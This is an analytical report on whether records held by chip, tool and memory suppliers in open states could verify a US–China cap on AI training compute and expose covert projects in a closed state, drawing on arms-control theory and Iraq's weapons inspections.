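# Whether democratic control of the chip supply chain offsets closed states' advantage in hiding AI projects

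## The question, the chip supply chain and the terms used

Suppose the United States and China sign an agreement that caps the computing power either country may use to train an AI model. Each government would then worry that an undeclared data centre in the other country is training a model well above the cap.

China could probably hide an AI project more easily than the United States could. An American project would have to stay out of newspapers, court filings, company accounts and its workers' conversations. The Chinese government can put pressure on all of these sources. China is in this respect a closed state, one whose press, courts, companies and citizens cannot freely disclose what the government wants hidden. A closed state's concealment advantage is how much more easily it can break an agreement undetected than an open state can.

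In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas describes one way China could hide a large AI project. It could put clusters of AI chips inside aluminium smelters, or in industrial parks near big hydroelectric dams such as the Three Gorges, where their power draw would blend into ordinary industrial use. Harithas suggests that the United States might learn of a major Chinese advance only one or two years late. He is describing a scenario and names no actual hidden site, but the power figures make it somewhat plausible. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI. *AI Chip Sales*, the group's database of shipments, puts a data centre's total draw at roughly twice that of its chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips would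 then need about 200 megawatts, which would be easier to hide next to a smelter than in a suburb.

A closed state also needs chips to fill the building. The most advanced chips, and the tools and memory that go into making them, come mainly from firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those firms know what they sold, to whom, and where it went, a gap in their records might reveal the project hidden in the smelter. In this report, supplier-side verification means checks that rely on the makers and exporters of chips, tools and memory rather than on access to the buyer's territory. The question is how far these checks can offset a closed state's concealment advantage, and for how long, as China learns to make its own chips.

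### What verification has to establish

Verification means checking, without relying on a party's word, whether it is keeping an agreement. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) say in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states may refuse to sign an agreement without it. On the technical side, they think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, given serious effort. One of their schemes calls for a shared data centre that both sides have vetted and that can run private computations, plus special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres that inspectors already know about.

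Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. An inspector must first establish that declared computing complies with the rules, meaning that the owner described the work truthfully and that the resulting model passes any tests the agreement sets. The second task is to establish that no large-scale undeclared computing exists. This could be unreported work in a known data centre, a hidden data centre, or a large number of chips scattered over many small sites.

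Supplier-side verification is mainly relevant to hidden data centres and scattered chips. A closed state's advantage is also largest in these two cases, because a government that has declared a data centre and let inspectors in has already given up most of its secrecy there.

It would be a mistake to treat hidden sites as a leftover to deal with once the monitoring of declared sites works well. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat who wants to avoid detection will choose whichever kind of violation inspectors are least likely to notice. The chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the chance of catching it at the weakest point. Perfect monitors in every declared data centre do little good if a country can put 100,000 chips somewhere else. (The rule is approximate. A cheat could also combine a small violation in a declared site with a small hidden one, and the paper suggests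 setting the thresholds for each lower to allow for this.)

The paper defines "large" as the work of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. It adds that a practical threshold might be much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, because leading projects were already near that scale in early 2025. Its methods cannot reliably check anything smaller.

Baker and colleagues argue for counting AI chips rather than looking for electricity use or telltale research. They say that electricity has too many other uses and that algorithms and data take up almost no physical space, whereas AI chips are bulky by comparison and have few other uses. MIRI, a research group that wants an international halt to the development of powerful AI, also favours tracking chips. Its *Summary* of a longer paper on verification recommends tracking them rather than data centres, because many data centres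 train no AI and because the chip supply chain is so concentrated.

Suppliers matter for a further reason when the buyer is a closed state. Of the six methods that Baker and colleagues review, three monitor chips, either from inside or with attached devices, so they require chips that the inspector can vouch for or access. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblowing is the simplest to set up, but its effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and a government that can punish disclosure can do a lot to influence that loyalty. That leaves intelligence agencies, which would be looking anyway, and whatever someone outside the country can learn from the chips' history.

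### From design to sale

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. The supply chain starts with the chip's designer. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia, an American company, accounted for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and for over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon and AMD, all American, make up most of the rest. Broadcom, another American firm, does the physical design of Google's TPU chip and places the orders with the factory, according to Epoch AI. Huawei, the Chinese designer of the Ascend series, supplied about 6% of chips in 2025 through a separate manufacturing chain.

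Most chip designers don't own a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A fab prints the circuit onto the wafer layer by layer with light, a process called lithography. Fabs print most layers with deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts ASML's share of the whole lithography market at about 83% and reports that it shipped 48 EUV machines and 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025. An EUV machine can weigh 165 tons, and so few ship each year that they are not hard to track.

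Fabs also need other tools to deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* lists the same five leading suppliers as the year before: ASML, the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The US House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025) reports that each earned between 36% and 44% of its 2024 revenue in China.

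Fabrication is even more concentrated. Counterpoint Research puts Taiwan's TSMC at 75% of contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for South Korea's Samsung and 5% for SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 72.5% in the previous quarter. These figures cover all kinds of chips, including those for phones and cars. TSMC's position is stronger in AI chips alone, and Epoch AI says that nearly the entire world supply of them passes through the company.

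The processor then needs memory beside it that can supply data quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking memory chips, and it is the most expensive part of the finished product. Three firms make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The Chinese memory maker CXMT had reached 10% of the market for DRAM, the broader class of working memory, up from 4% a year before, but it does not appear in the HBM ranking.

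Packaging joins the processor to the memory stacks. Leading AI chips use a method TSMC calls CoWoS, which places them side by side on a thin sheet of silicon, as Epoch AI explains. TSMC essentially controls this stage too, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

HBM and packaging look like better places than wafers to count AI chips from the supply side. Apple and Qualcomm buy advanced wafers for other products, so a wafer leaving the fab could end up in a phone. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of both CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply, by value, in 2025, so almost anyone who buys either is building AI chips.

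After packaging, more companies handle the chips, which makes them harder to track. Contract manufacturers mount the chips in servers and racks. Foxconn of Taiwan has nearly 40% of the world AI server market, according to Outlook Business' *Foxconn Eyes ‘High Double-Digit’ AI Server Growth; Focus on Production Capacity*. DIGITIMES's *Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta to sustain trillion-dollar revenue on AI server in 2026* lists Wistron and Quanta as the other two of Taiwan's big three. TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) adds Inventec and Wiwynn, which concentrate on servers for custom chips such as Google's, and notes that the Taiwanese builders are expanding in the United States and Mexico. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, but Epoch AI cites an estimate from 2023 that these brought in only about a fifth of its data-centre revenue. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or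 sell many of the rest, so the company that knows most about a chip is often not the one that knows the customer.

Most customers are easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But owners rent their machines out, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it. Even if a supplier could trace every chip, someone would still have to ask the cloud company who was training what on it.

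### The argument and what would test it

The case for supplier-side verification comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Large AI projects need many advanced chips. Epoch AI puts the number at tens to hundreds of thousands for a frontier project. Better algorithms could lower it. Models of hidden projects test this premise, since they estimate how many chips could escape notice and how much a government could do with them.
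2. Few suppliers make these chips, or the tools and memory behind them. The test is production data: what Chinese factories turn out, and what they still have to import.
3. Suppliers can count their chips and trace them after sale. Technical trials of location verification, meaning checks that a chip is where its owner says it is, show what tracing could achieve. Smuggling data show how well it works now.
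4. The suppliers sit in open states, where a firm would find it hard to falsify its records on a government's behalf. The conduct of governments matters most here, because a record verifies nothing if its holder refuses to share it or the other side refuses to believe it.
5. So the buyer's secrecy matters less. Theories of arms control and of supply networks bear on whether this follows from the rest. The history of weapons programmes shows whether suppliers' records have ever exposed a state with something to hide.

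The stage-by-stage figures strongly support the second premise for the present. But the conclusion could be false even if all four premises are true, because chips will already have been sold before an agreement begins. A country's unaccounted stock is the chips in the country when the agreement begins whose location the other side does not know. A covert project, meaning a secret AI development effort that breaks the agreement, could use these chips without buying more, and keeping better records from then on would not reveal where they are.

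Openness already achieves part of what the fourth premise requires. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter, and Epoch AI can divide that revenue by estimated prices to estimate how many chips Nvidia sold. This method gave 2.54 million Blackwell chips sold outside China through October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million stated by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. For Huawei, Epoch AI has to rely on estimates from third-party analysts. However, Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, states in its annual report how many units it made and sold.

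Supplier records mostly help the United States, which is a difficulty for the argument. In the opening case China also fears a hidden data centre, but the records that might reveal an American one belong to American firms and to firms in countries friendly to the United States. Chinese officials would have to trust those records or find a way to audit them. Baker and colleagues note the same difficulty with security features built into chips, listing untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges. Supplier-side verification might therefore reassure Washington a good deal but Beijing hardly at all, in which case Beijing would need another reason to sign.

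### Denying chips and seeing chips

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain run by so few firms or states that they can monitor it or cut it off. Governments have so far put most of their effort into cutting off supply. The United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, changing the rules repeatedly, and it and several allies also control exports of chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The House Select Committee on the CCP calls chipmaking equipment a "crucial chokepoint" and wants tighter controls to preserve it. The main aim is for China to have fewer chips, and knowing where the chips are is secondary.

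Visibility would mean selling some or all of the chips and tracking where they go. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how buyers use their chips, governments might replace some sweeping bans with verified exports. They use "verification" to mean only detecting violations, and treat deciding on penalties as a separate step. One penalty they list is cutting off supply, so a country that sells chips under supervision can also threaten to stop selling them.

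The two policies can conflict. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's separate manufacturing chain to export controls, and foreign suppliers have no record of the chips that chain produces. Controls also encourage buyers to hoard. Epoch AI estimates that about 38% of the world's HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 did not go to the four big American chip designers, which is consistent with reports that Chinese firms were stockpiling ahead of new US rules. Outsiders could detect this gap from their own estimates, but they could not tell from it where the memory went. The leftover share also includes designers that Epoch AI does not track, unused capacity and estimation error.

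Sales also give a supplier more visibility when the product is a chip than when it is a chipmaking tool. A chip supplier has to track only the chips it sells, while a lithography machine lets its buyer make many more chips that the machine's supplier will never see. The committee's preference for denial therefore makes more sense for tools than for chips, even to someone who cares only about verification.

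### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in computing power that counting them is misleading. In the CSIS essay, Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, a ratio of three to one. More than half of China's chips were models that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market, so the gap in computing power was wider, as Harithas acknowledges.

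The usual unit for comparing different AI chips is the H100-equivalent, which is the peak 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

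World AI computing capacity was around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A hidden cluster of 100,000 would be 0.5% of that. Most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales have an error margin of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so public data of this kind could not reveal such a cluster. To find it, suppliers would need records of individual chips.

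The H100-equivalent is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. It leaves out memory, so the H200 and H100 count as about the same, though the H200 has 141 gigabytes to the H100's 80, which is the main difference between them. It also leaves out the networking that lets thousands of chips work on a single model, without which even a large number of chips makes a poor training cluster, and the software, which determines how much of the peak speed a developer gets. An estimate of a country's capacity in H100-equivalents could therefore be a poor guide to what the country can train.

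Chip designers would also adapt their products to a cap written in this unit. Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, variants of its leading chips designed to comply with US export rules, until the United States banned those sales in October 2023. By February 2024 it was shipping another variant, the H20.

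## What theories of arms control and supply networks predict

### Why a closed state should find hiding easier

Newspapers, courts, company accounts, local permit offices and talkative workers could each expose a secret American data centre. The project might escape exposure by any one of them, but to stay secret it would have to escape them all for as long as it ran. A rival watching a closed state has to rely mainly on its own spies and satellites.

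*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) found that during the Cold War the United States believed its openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union, and therefore favoured inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. For example, at a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower made his Open Skies proposal, which called for the two countries to exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The United States had much more to learn from this than the Soviet Union did, because Soviet diplomats could already read American newspapers and buy American maps. The Soviet leadership rejected the plan as a cover for spying.

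Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply the argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written in July for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. They assert that China wants AI arms control partly because it "intends to cheat", and compare this to Germany's conduct under the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. They argue that American courts would make American firms obey a treaty, while Communist Party members would ensure that Chinese firms did not. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) added in an August paper that the United States is slow to call out violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

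Dodge and Hochberg support the claim about China's intentions with its record on trade agreements, which is indirect evidence at best. They also cite Versailles, but by their own account the other parties knew about the German violations and lacked the political will to act, so better verification would have changed little.

Coe and Vaynman point out that good enough monitoring deters even a state that would like to cheat, because it expects to be caught and punished. In a later book, Vaynman finds that states have sometimes taken a calculated risk and signed agreements with intensive verification even though they expected deception.

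### Closed states leak and open states keep secrets

Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States before the Gulf War of 1991. For years afterwards it hid parts of that programme and most of its biological weapons programme, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. So closed states do leak, but Coe and Vaynman call this defection a matter of chance, and an agreement can't rely on chance defections. A leak may also come too late. If a covert project needs only months to train its model, a defector who comes forward three years later will expose it only after the training is finished.

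Secrecy can hurt a closed state even when it has nothing to hide. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet in 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that the programmes were still running. The agencies had almost no direct evidence, but they knew Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them. China could face the same false suspicion under an AI agreement, which would give it its own reason to want records that Washington believes.

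Open states have also run large secret programmes. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes STELLARWIND, a surveillance programme that the United States began after the attacks of September 2001. The government's own lawyers eventually found it illegal. Under a later programme, PRISM, the government could compel technology companies to hand over foreigners' data, and some firms also cooperated through undisclosed arrangements. Much of this stayed secret until Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed it in 2013.

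Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that American companies can keep a government secret for years. But someone eventually leaked the secret, which led to legal reforms, and closed states are better able to silence such people. Tapping cables also takes much less equipment than training a large AI model. Closed states' advantage in hiding projects therefore looks real, though smaller than a simple contrast between open and closed states would imply.

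### Inspections can reveal too much

The obvious answer to secrecy is to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model to explain why states so rarely do. One state is tempted to arm in secret and another tries to detect it. The first state will keep to a deal if what it expects to lose by cheating is at least as large as what it expects to gain. Leaving out the model's small discount for later payoffs, the condition is:

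[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice it. G is the gain from arming successfully, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. S is the value the deal creates, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. The bracket on the left is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons or because monitors notice it first.

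With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 10 for G, 0.2 for k and 2 for S, the right-hand side is 0.8 and the bracket must be at least 0.4. Monitors then need only about a one-in-three chance of noticing an attempt in each period. Coe and Vaynman prove that, in general, monitoring never has to be perfect, since both sides gain from a deal that holds. But the required chance of detection rises with the temptation to cheat. If a secret lead in AI could become permanent, G would be enormous and monitoring would have to be very good.

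States will also accept only so much monitoring. Inspectors who check for forbidden weapons also learn things their government could use in a war. A deal is possible only if some level of access reveals enough to deter cheating but is still safe enough for the state under inspection. Saddam Hussein's palaces, for example, were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspections at such sites even after it had stopped the work that inspectors were looking for.

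Coe and Vaynman expect this problem to be worse for closed states, which have more secrets near any given site. Open states have it too. In the early 1930s British ministers resisted arms inspections because inspectors would have seen how little Britain had in its stores, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

Supplier-side verification could ease the problem because it would raise the model's τ without requiring entry to the buyer's territory or revealing what is inside it. The closest precedents are agreements that states could monitor from outside. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies and reporters could see it in the dockyard. American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to the arrival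 of good satellite surveillance.

The benefit is greatest for a count of sales, from which the supplier's government learns little that the supplier didn't already know. Tracking chips after sale is more intrusive, because a list of where a country keeps its AI chips can also be used to choose targets, and some of those chips may be in military or intelligence facilities.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that even narrow data can reveal a lot when analysts combine it with data on power use, hiring and supply-chain movements. For example, figures on chip availability and outages might show how reliable a country's computing base is. Daley expects AI to make such inferences easier, so better monitoring could make states less willing to accept it.

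Careful design can reduce what monitoring reveals. In the first round of talks on the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. Its later proposal covered one production facility, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Both sides signed in 1987, knowing that some violations could go undetected.

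### Telling forbidden computing from permitted computing

A data centre that breaks the cap may look exactly like one that complies. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied this kind of problem across 24 military technologies. They asked how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need closer access to detect cheating when the uses look alike, but that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

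| Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widespread is the technology? | Example | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Niche | Long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| No | Niche | Nuclear fuel production | Agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Yes | Widespread | Warships | Agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
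| No | Widespread | Cyber weapons, drones | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row the "dead zone". Space technology moved into this zone over time. Early satellites had few uses and American intelligence could identify them fairly well, so the 1967 treaty against placing nuclear weapons in orbit needed no verification provisions. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans refused but could not find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless, and three rounds of talks failed.

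Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone too, and expect attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Their argument concerns limits on military AI, where an inspector would have to look inside a system to learn its purpose. An inspector enforcing a cap on computing would not need to know the purpose, because a training run above the cap is a violation whether the resulting model has a military or civilian use.

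An agreement can also make inspection easier by requiring states to declare every large cluster of AI chips. Any undeclared cluster would then be a violation, so inspectors would not need to establish what it was for. Nuclear inspectors rely on a similar rule when they account for fuel. This is the best theoretical argument for counting chips, but Vaynman and Volpe did not test it. Their data cover weapons and weapon platforms and exclude components such as microprocessors. They also say that most of the technologies they excluded are hard to distinguish and widely used, which gives some reason to doubt that the argument holds for chips.

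Daley places large AI clusters between missile silos, which are easy to see and serve one purpose, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. A cluster is a big industrial installation that needs power, cooling and scarce chips. But it can serve a commercial product and an intelligence agency on the same day, so inspections inside it remain sensitive.

Dodge and Hochberg are more pessimistic. They say that computing time, trained models and engineering talent can't be inspected, and cite the diversion of restricted chips as evidence that enforcement would fail. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote this part of their article.) They would rather the United States and its allies deny China the chips and tools. But an embargo also depends on knowing where chips go, so if diversion makes a treaty unenforceable, it weakens an embargo too.

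### Watching a hub and cutting it off

Economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because each new user gains by joining a hub that many others already use. Farrell and Newman, also political scientists, argue that this gives power to the states where the hubs are. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s for convenience, and by 2016 about 11,000 financial institutions depended on it.

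A state with authority over a hub can learn what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. Supplier-side verification depends on this effect. The state can also shut a rival out of the hub, as it does with an export ban, which they call the chokepoint effect.

To gather information through a hub on its territory, or to use the hub to cut off other countries, a state needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub to cooperate. The United States had these for gathering information from internet companies, but had no comparable legal means of making them cut off other countries. Where several states share control of the hubs, they may have to act together. This applies to AI chips, since no single government has authority over all of Taiwanese fabs, Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory.

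Farrell and Newman predict that heavy use of this power weakens it. Users stay with a hub until the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, and a state that has been cut off, or fears it will be, starts looking for alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain's central place in trade, finance and insurance gave its military planners unusually good information about where strategic goods went. Germany responded to Britain's control of undersea telegraph cables by developing wireless. After the United States cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government appears to have begun a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chips.

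Farrell and Newman note that a country that leaves a hub becomes harder to monitor and to cut off. Foreign suppliers already cannot observe Huawei's separate manufacturing chain. Monitoring can also drive buyers away, because a buyer that knows its supplier reports to a rival government has reason to look for another. This incentive is probably weaker than under an export ban, since the buyer still gets the chips.

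The theory gives no timescale for this. Farrell and Newman think established networks are hard to leave in the short to medium term, and a chip industry is much harder to replace than a messaging service. They have since become more doubtful about American control. They argued in *The Weaponized World Economy*, in Foreign Affairs, that other powers can now exploit chokepoints of their own, such as China's hold on rare earths. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post on his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell suspected that controlling future technologies would be much harder than American planners assumed, partly because he believed human-level AI was not close. This is relevant to whether an American lead would last, but has little bearing on whether suppliers can count chips.

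### An accounting identity for hidden chips

The theories suggest what to look for, but a verifier needs a number. Take all the AI chips in a country on some date after an agreement begins. The total is the chips that were there at the start, plus imports since then, plus domestic output since then, less the chips that have worn out. The other side knows about some of the chips in each group. Subtracting those leaves:

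Hidden chips = unaccounted stock + undetected imports + undeclared domestic output − hidden chips that have worn out

In symbols:

H = U + I + D − R

Each term is in H100-equivalents. U is fixed on the day the agreement begins, while I, D and R add up over time.

The identity assumes that inspectors check chips that leave declared sites. Otherwise an owner could report a working chip as scrap and move it to a hidden site. The identity also leaves out chips that a covert project rents in another country, where the cloud company would have to notice the misuse.

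Foreign suppliers can do the most about undetected imports (I). If they know how many chips they made and can confirm where all but a few of them are, undetected imports can't exceed the number unaccounted for.

Suppliers can observe U only in part. Comparing their records of open sales to a country with the country's declaration would show how many chips are missing, but not where they are. The records also leave out chips smuggled in through third countries and chips the country made itself. For R, suppliers can use warranty claims to estimate how often chips fail, but they can't check how hard a hidden site is running them.

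D escapes them almost entirely, since they have no record of chips that Chinese firms make and sell at home. They may still know about the ingredients. Suppose each chip needs m stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the country can have obtained at most M stacks since the agreement began, including any it had stockpiled. Then:

D ≤ M/m − declared domestic output

This ceiling is useful while the memory comes from abroad. Once Chinese firms make their own, M includes a quantity that foreigners can't observe. Chipmaking tools give a looser ceiling, because a lithography machine sold before the agreement can keep printing chips for years. However, a single foreign input that China can neither replace nor stockpile would limit D, even if China made everything else at home.

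The balance between the terms also shifts with time. Suppose hidden imports arrive at a steady rate of i per year and undeclared domestic output at d per year, and a fraction r of the hidden chips wears out each year. After t years:

H(t) = Ue^(−rt) + [(i + d)/r] × (1 − e^(−rt))

The term that begins with U is what remains of the original unaccounted stock, and it shrinks towards zero. The rest grows towards (i + d)/r. If a tenth of the hidden chips wore out each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, this second part would level off at ten times the yearly inflow. The original stock therefore matters most in an agreement's early years, and new chips matter more later. If suppliers have closed off smuggling, nearly all of the new chips will be made domestically.

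### When hidden chips would matter

Supplier-side verification offsets a closed state's concealment advantage if it keeps the number of hidden chips (H) below the number that would matter (N). The other side doesn't know H, so it has to use the highest value the evidence allows. It would add the highest plausible figures for U, I and D, subtract the lowest plausible figure for R, and check whether the result is below N. Large uncertainty about just one term could be enough to fail the test.

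Coe and Vaynman find that monitoring can deter cheating without being perfect, so China would not have to become as transparent as the United States for monitoring to work. China might still be able to hide ten times as many chips as the United States could, but this would be harmless if the number were too small to matter.

Engineers can estimate what a given number of chips could do, but governments have to decide how much undetected cheating they can accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington was asking for seven, and that neither number came from a seismologist. American opponents of a ban also argued that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. They treated any chance of this as disqualifying, although digging such a cavity in secret would have been difficult.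 Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same by insisting on a very low N.

N also depends on time. Half as many chips can do roughly the same computation if they run for twice as long, so N is lower when violations take longer to discover. Better algorithms also lower N, because a covert project then needs less computation to reach the same result. An agreement could therefore start with H well below N and fail the test some years later, even if no one had smuggled or secretly made any chips.

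## What supplier records and controls revealed about past weapons programmes

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq first denied having a biological weapons programme, then admitted to some research by ten people. The inspectors disproved that account largely by working out how much food for bacteria Iraq had bought.

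### Seventeen missing tonnes

Laboratories grow bacteria in a nutrient called growth medium. Hospitals use a little of it to diagnose infections, while a germ weapons factory needs tonnes. UNSCOM (1995) reported in April of that year that an Iraqi state importer had bought nearly 39 tonnes in 1988. Iraq said this was for hospitals, but by its own figures all its hospitals together used less than 0.2 tonnes a year. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 missing. The hospitals would have needed more than 85 years to use that much, and the manufacturer guaranteed it for four or five. (The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which draws on a former inspector's account, gives 42 tonnes imported and 20 missing, perhaps because it counts every purchase before 1991.)

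Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. It said it had sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed them after the war. By this account, no drums had gone to regions without riots. Iraq later admitted that it had "recreated" the delivery papers.

Much of the evidence on purchases came from abroad. The *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), published by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, describes how inspectors identified one supplier from packaging they found in Iraq, then learned from that supplier what types and quantities it had sold. UNSCOM also wrote to several governments in December 1994. According to the news agency JTA, Israel replied with copies of papers showing that a British company, Oxoid, had sold Iraq 10 tons. When a member of the British Parliament asked the following April which Western companies had supplied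 Iraq, the government declined to go into detail (Hansard, 1995).

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological warfare agents in bulk at Al Hakam, a desert plant it had passed off as an animal feed factory. It still denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, whose defection Coe and Vaynman discuss, left for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). The growth medium therefore helps explain the first admission, while the defection explains most of what Iraq disclosed afterwards, including the names of two more production sites.

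This is probably the best historical evidence for supplier-side verification, because the alternatives had failed. UNMOVIC says that governments gave the inspectors lists of suspect sites, but that Al Hakam was not among them and none of the listed sites turned out to belong to the programme. Samples taken at Al Hakam in 1991 had tested negative. But Iraq's admission came seven years after the purchase, when the country had been defeated and was under sanctions, and inspectors had the right to enter any site without notice. Someone also had to go to Iraq and find the 22 tonnes before the inspectors could know how much was missing.

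Blocking exports worked less well than tracing them. In 1988, Iraq contracted to buy a 5,000-litre fermenter for its biological weapons programme, but the supplier's government refused an export licence. Iraq then moved nine fermenters from a veterinary laboratory to the programme's plant at Al Hakam. By UNSCOM's figures, they held about 14,000 litres in total, nearly three times the capacity of the one Iraq could not buy. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty with chips it had not accounted for, since a government could requisition those that a civilian company had bought legally.

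The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had decided in the 1990s to make its own growth medium. It found no direct evidence that Iraq had used this medium for anthrax. But if Iraq had been making its own in 1988, suppliers' sales records would not have shown the 39 tonnes that exposed its programme.

Missiles are a closer match for chips because each one has a serial number. A foreign supplier gave inspectors the number of missiles it had sold Iraq and their serial numbers, which UNMOVIC calls critical to accounting for the missiles. Iraq claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles on its own in 1991. UNSCOM later established that it had destroyed 83 and had added six to the count to hide that it was making missile engines itself. A state could also overstate how many chips it had scrapped, so inspectors would need to check such claims.

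### Iraq's nuclear purchases and the new reporting rules

Iraq's secret nuclear programme was much larger than its biological one. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* cites an initial cost estimate of about $5 billion and testimony to the US Senate that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers took part. Iraq ran the programme while under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that some of the work took place in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited.

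Supplier governments had extensive export records. The US Department of Commerce licensed over $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, and its files listed the equipment, date, value, buyer and claimed use. It released the list in March 1991, after the Gulf War. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* concludes from the list that American export controls had broken down on a massive scale. The files recorded what each buyer said the equipment was for, but a claim of civilian use is weak evidence unless someone visits the buyer to check.

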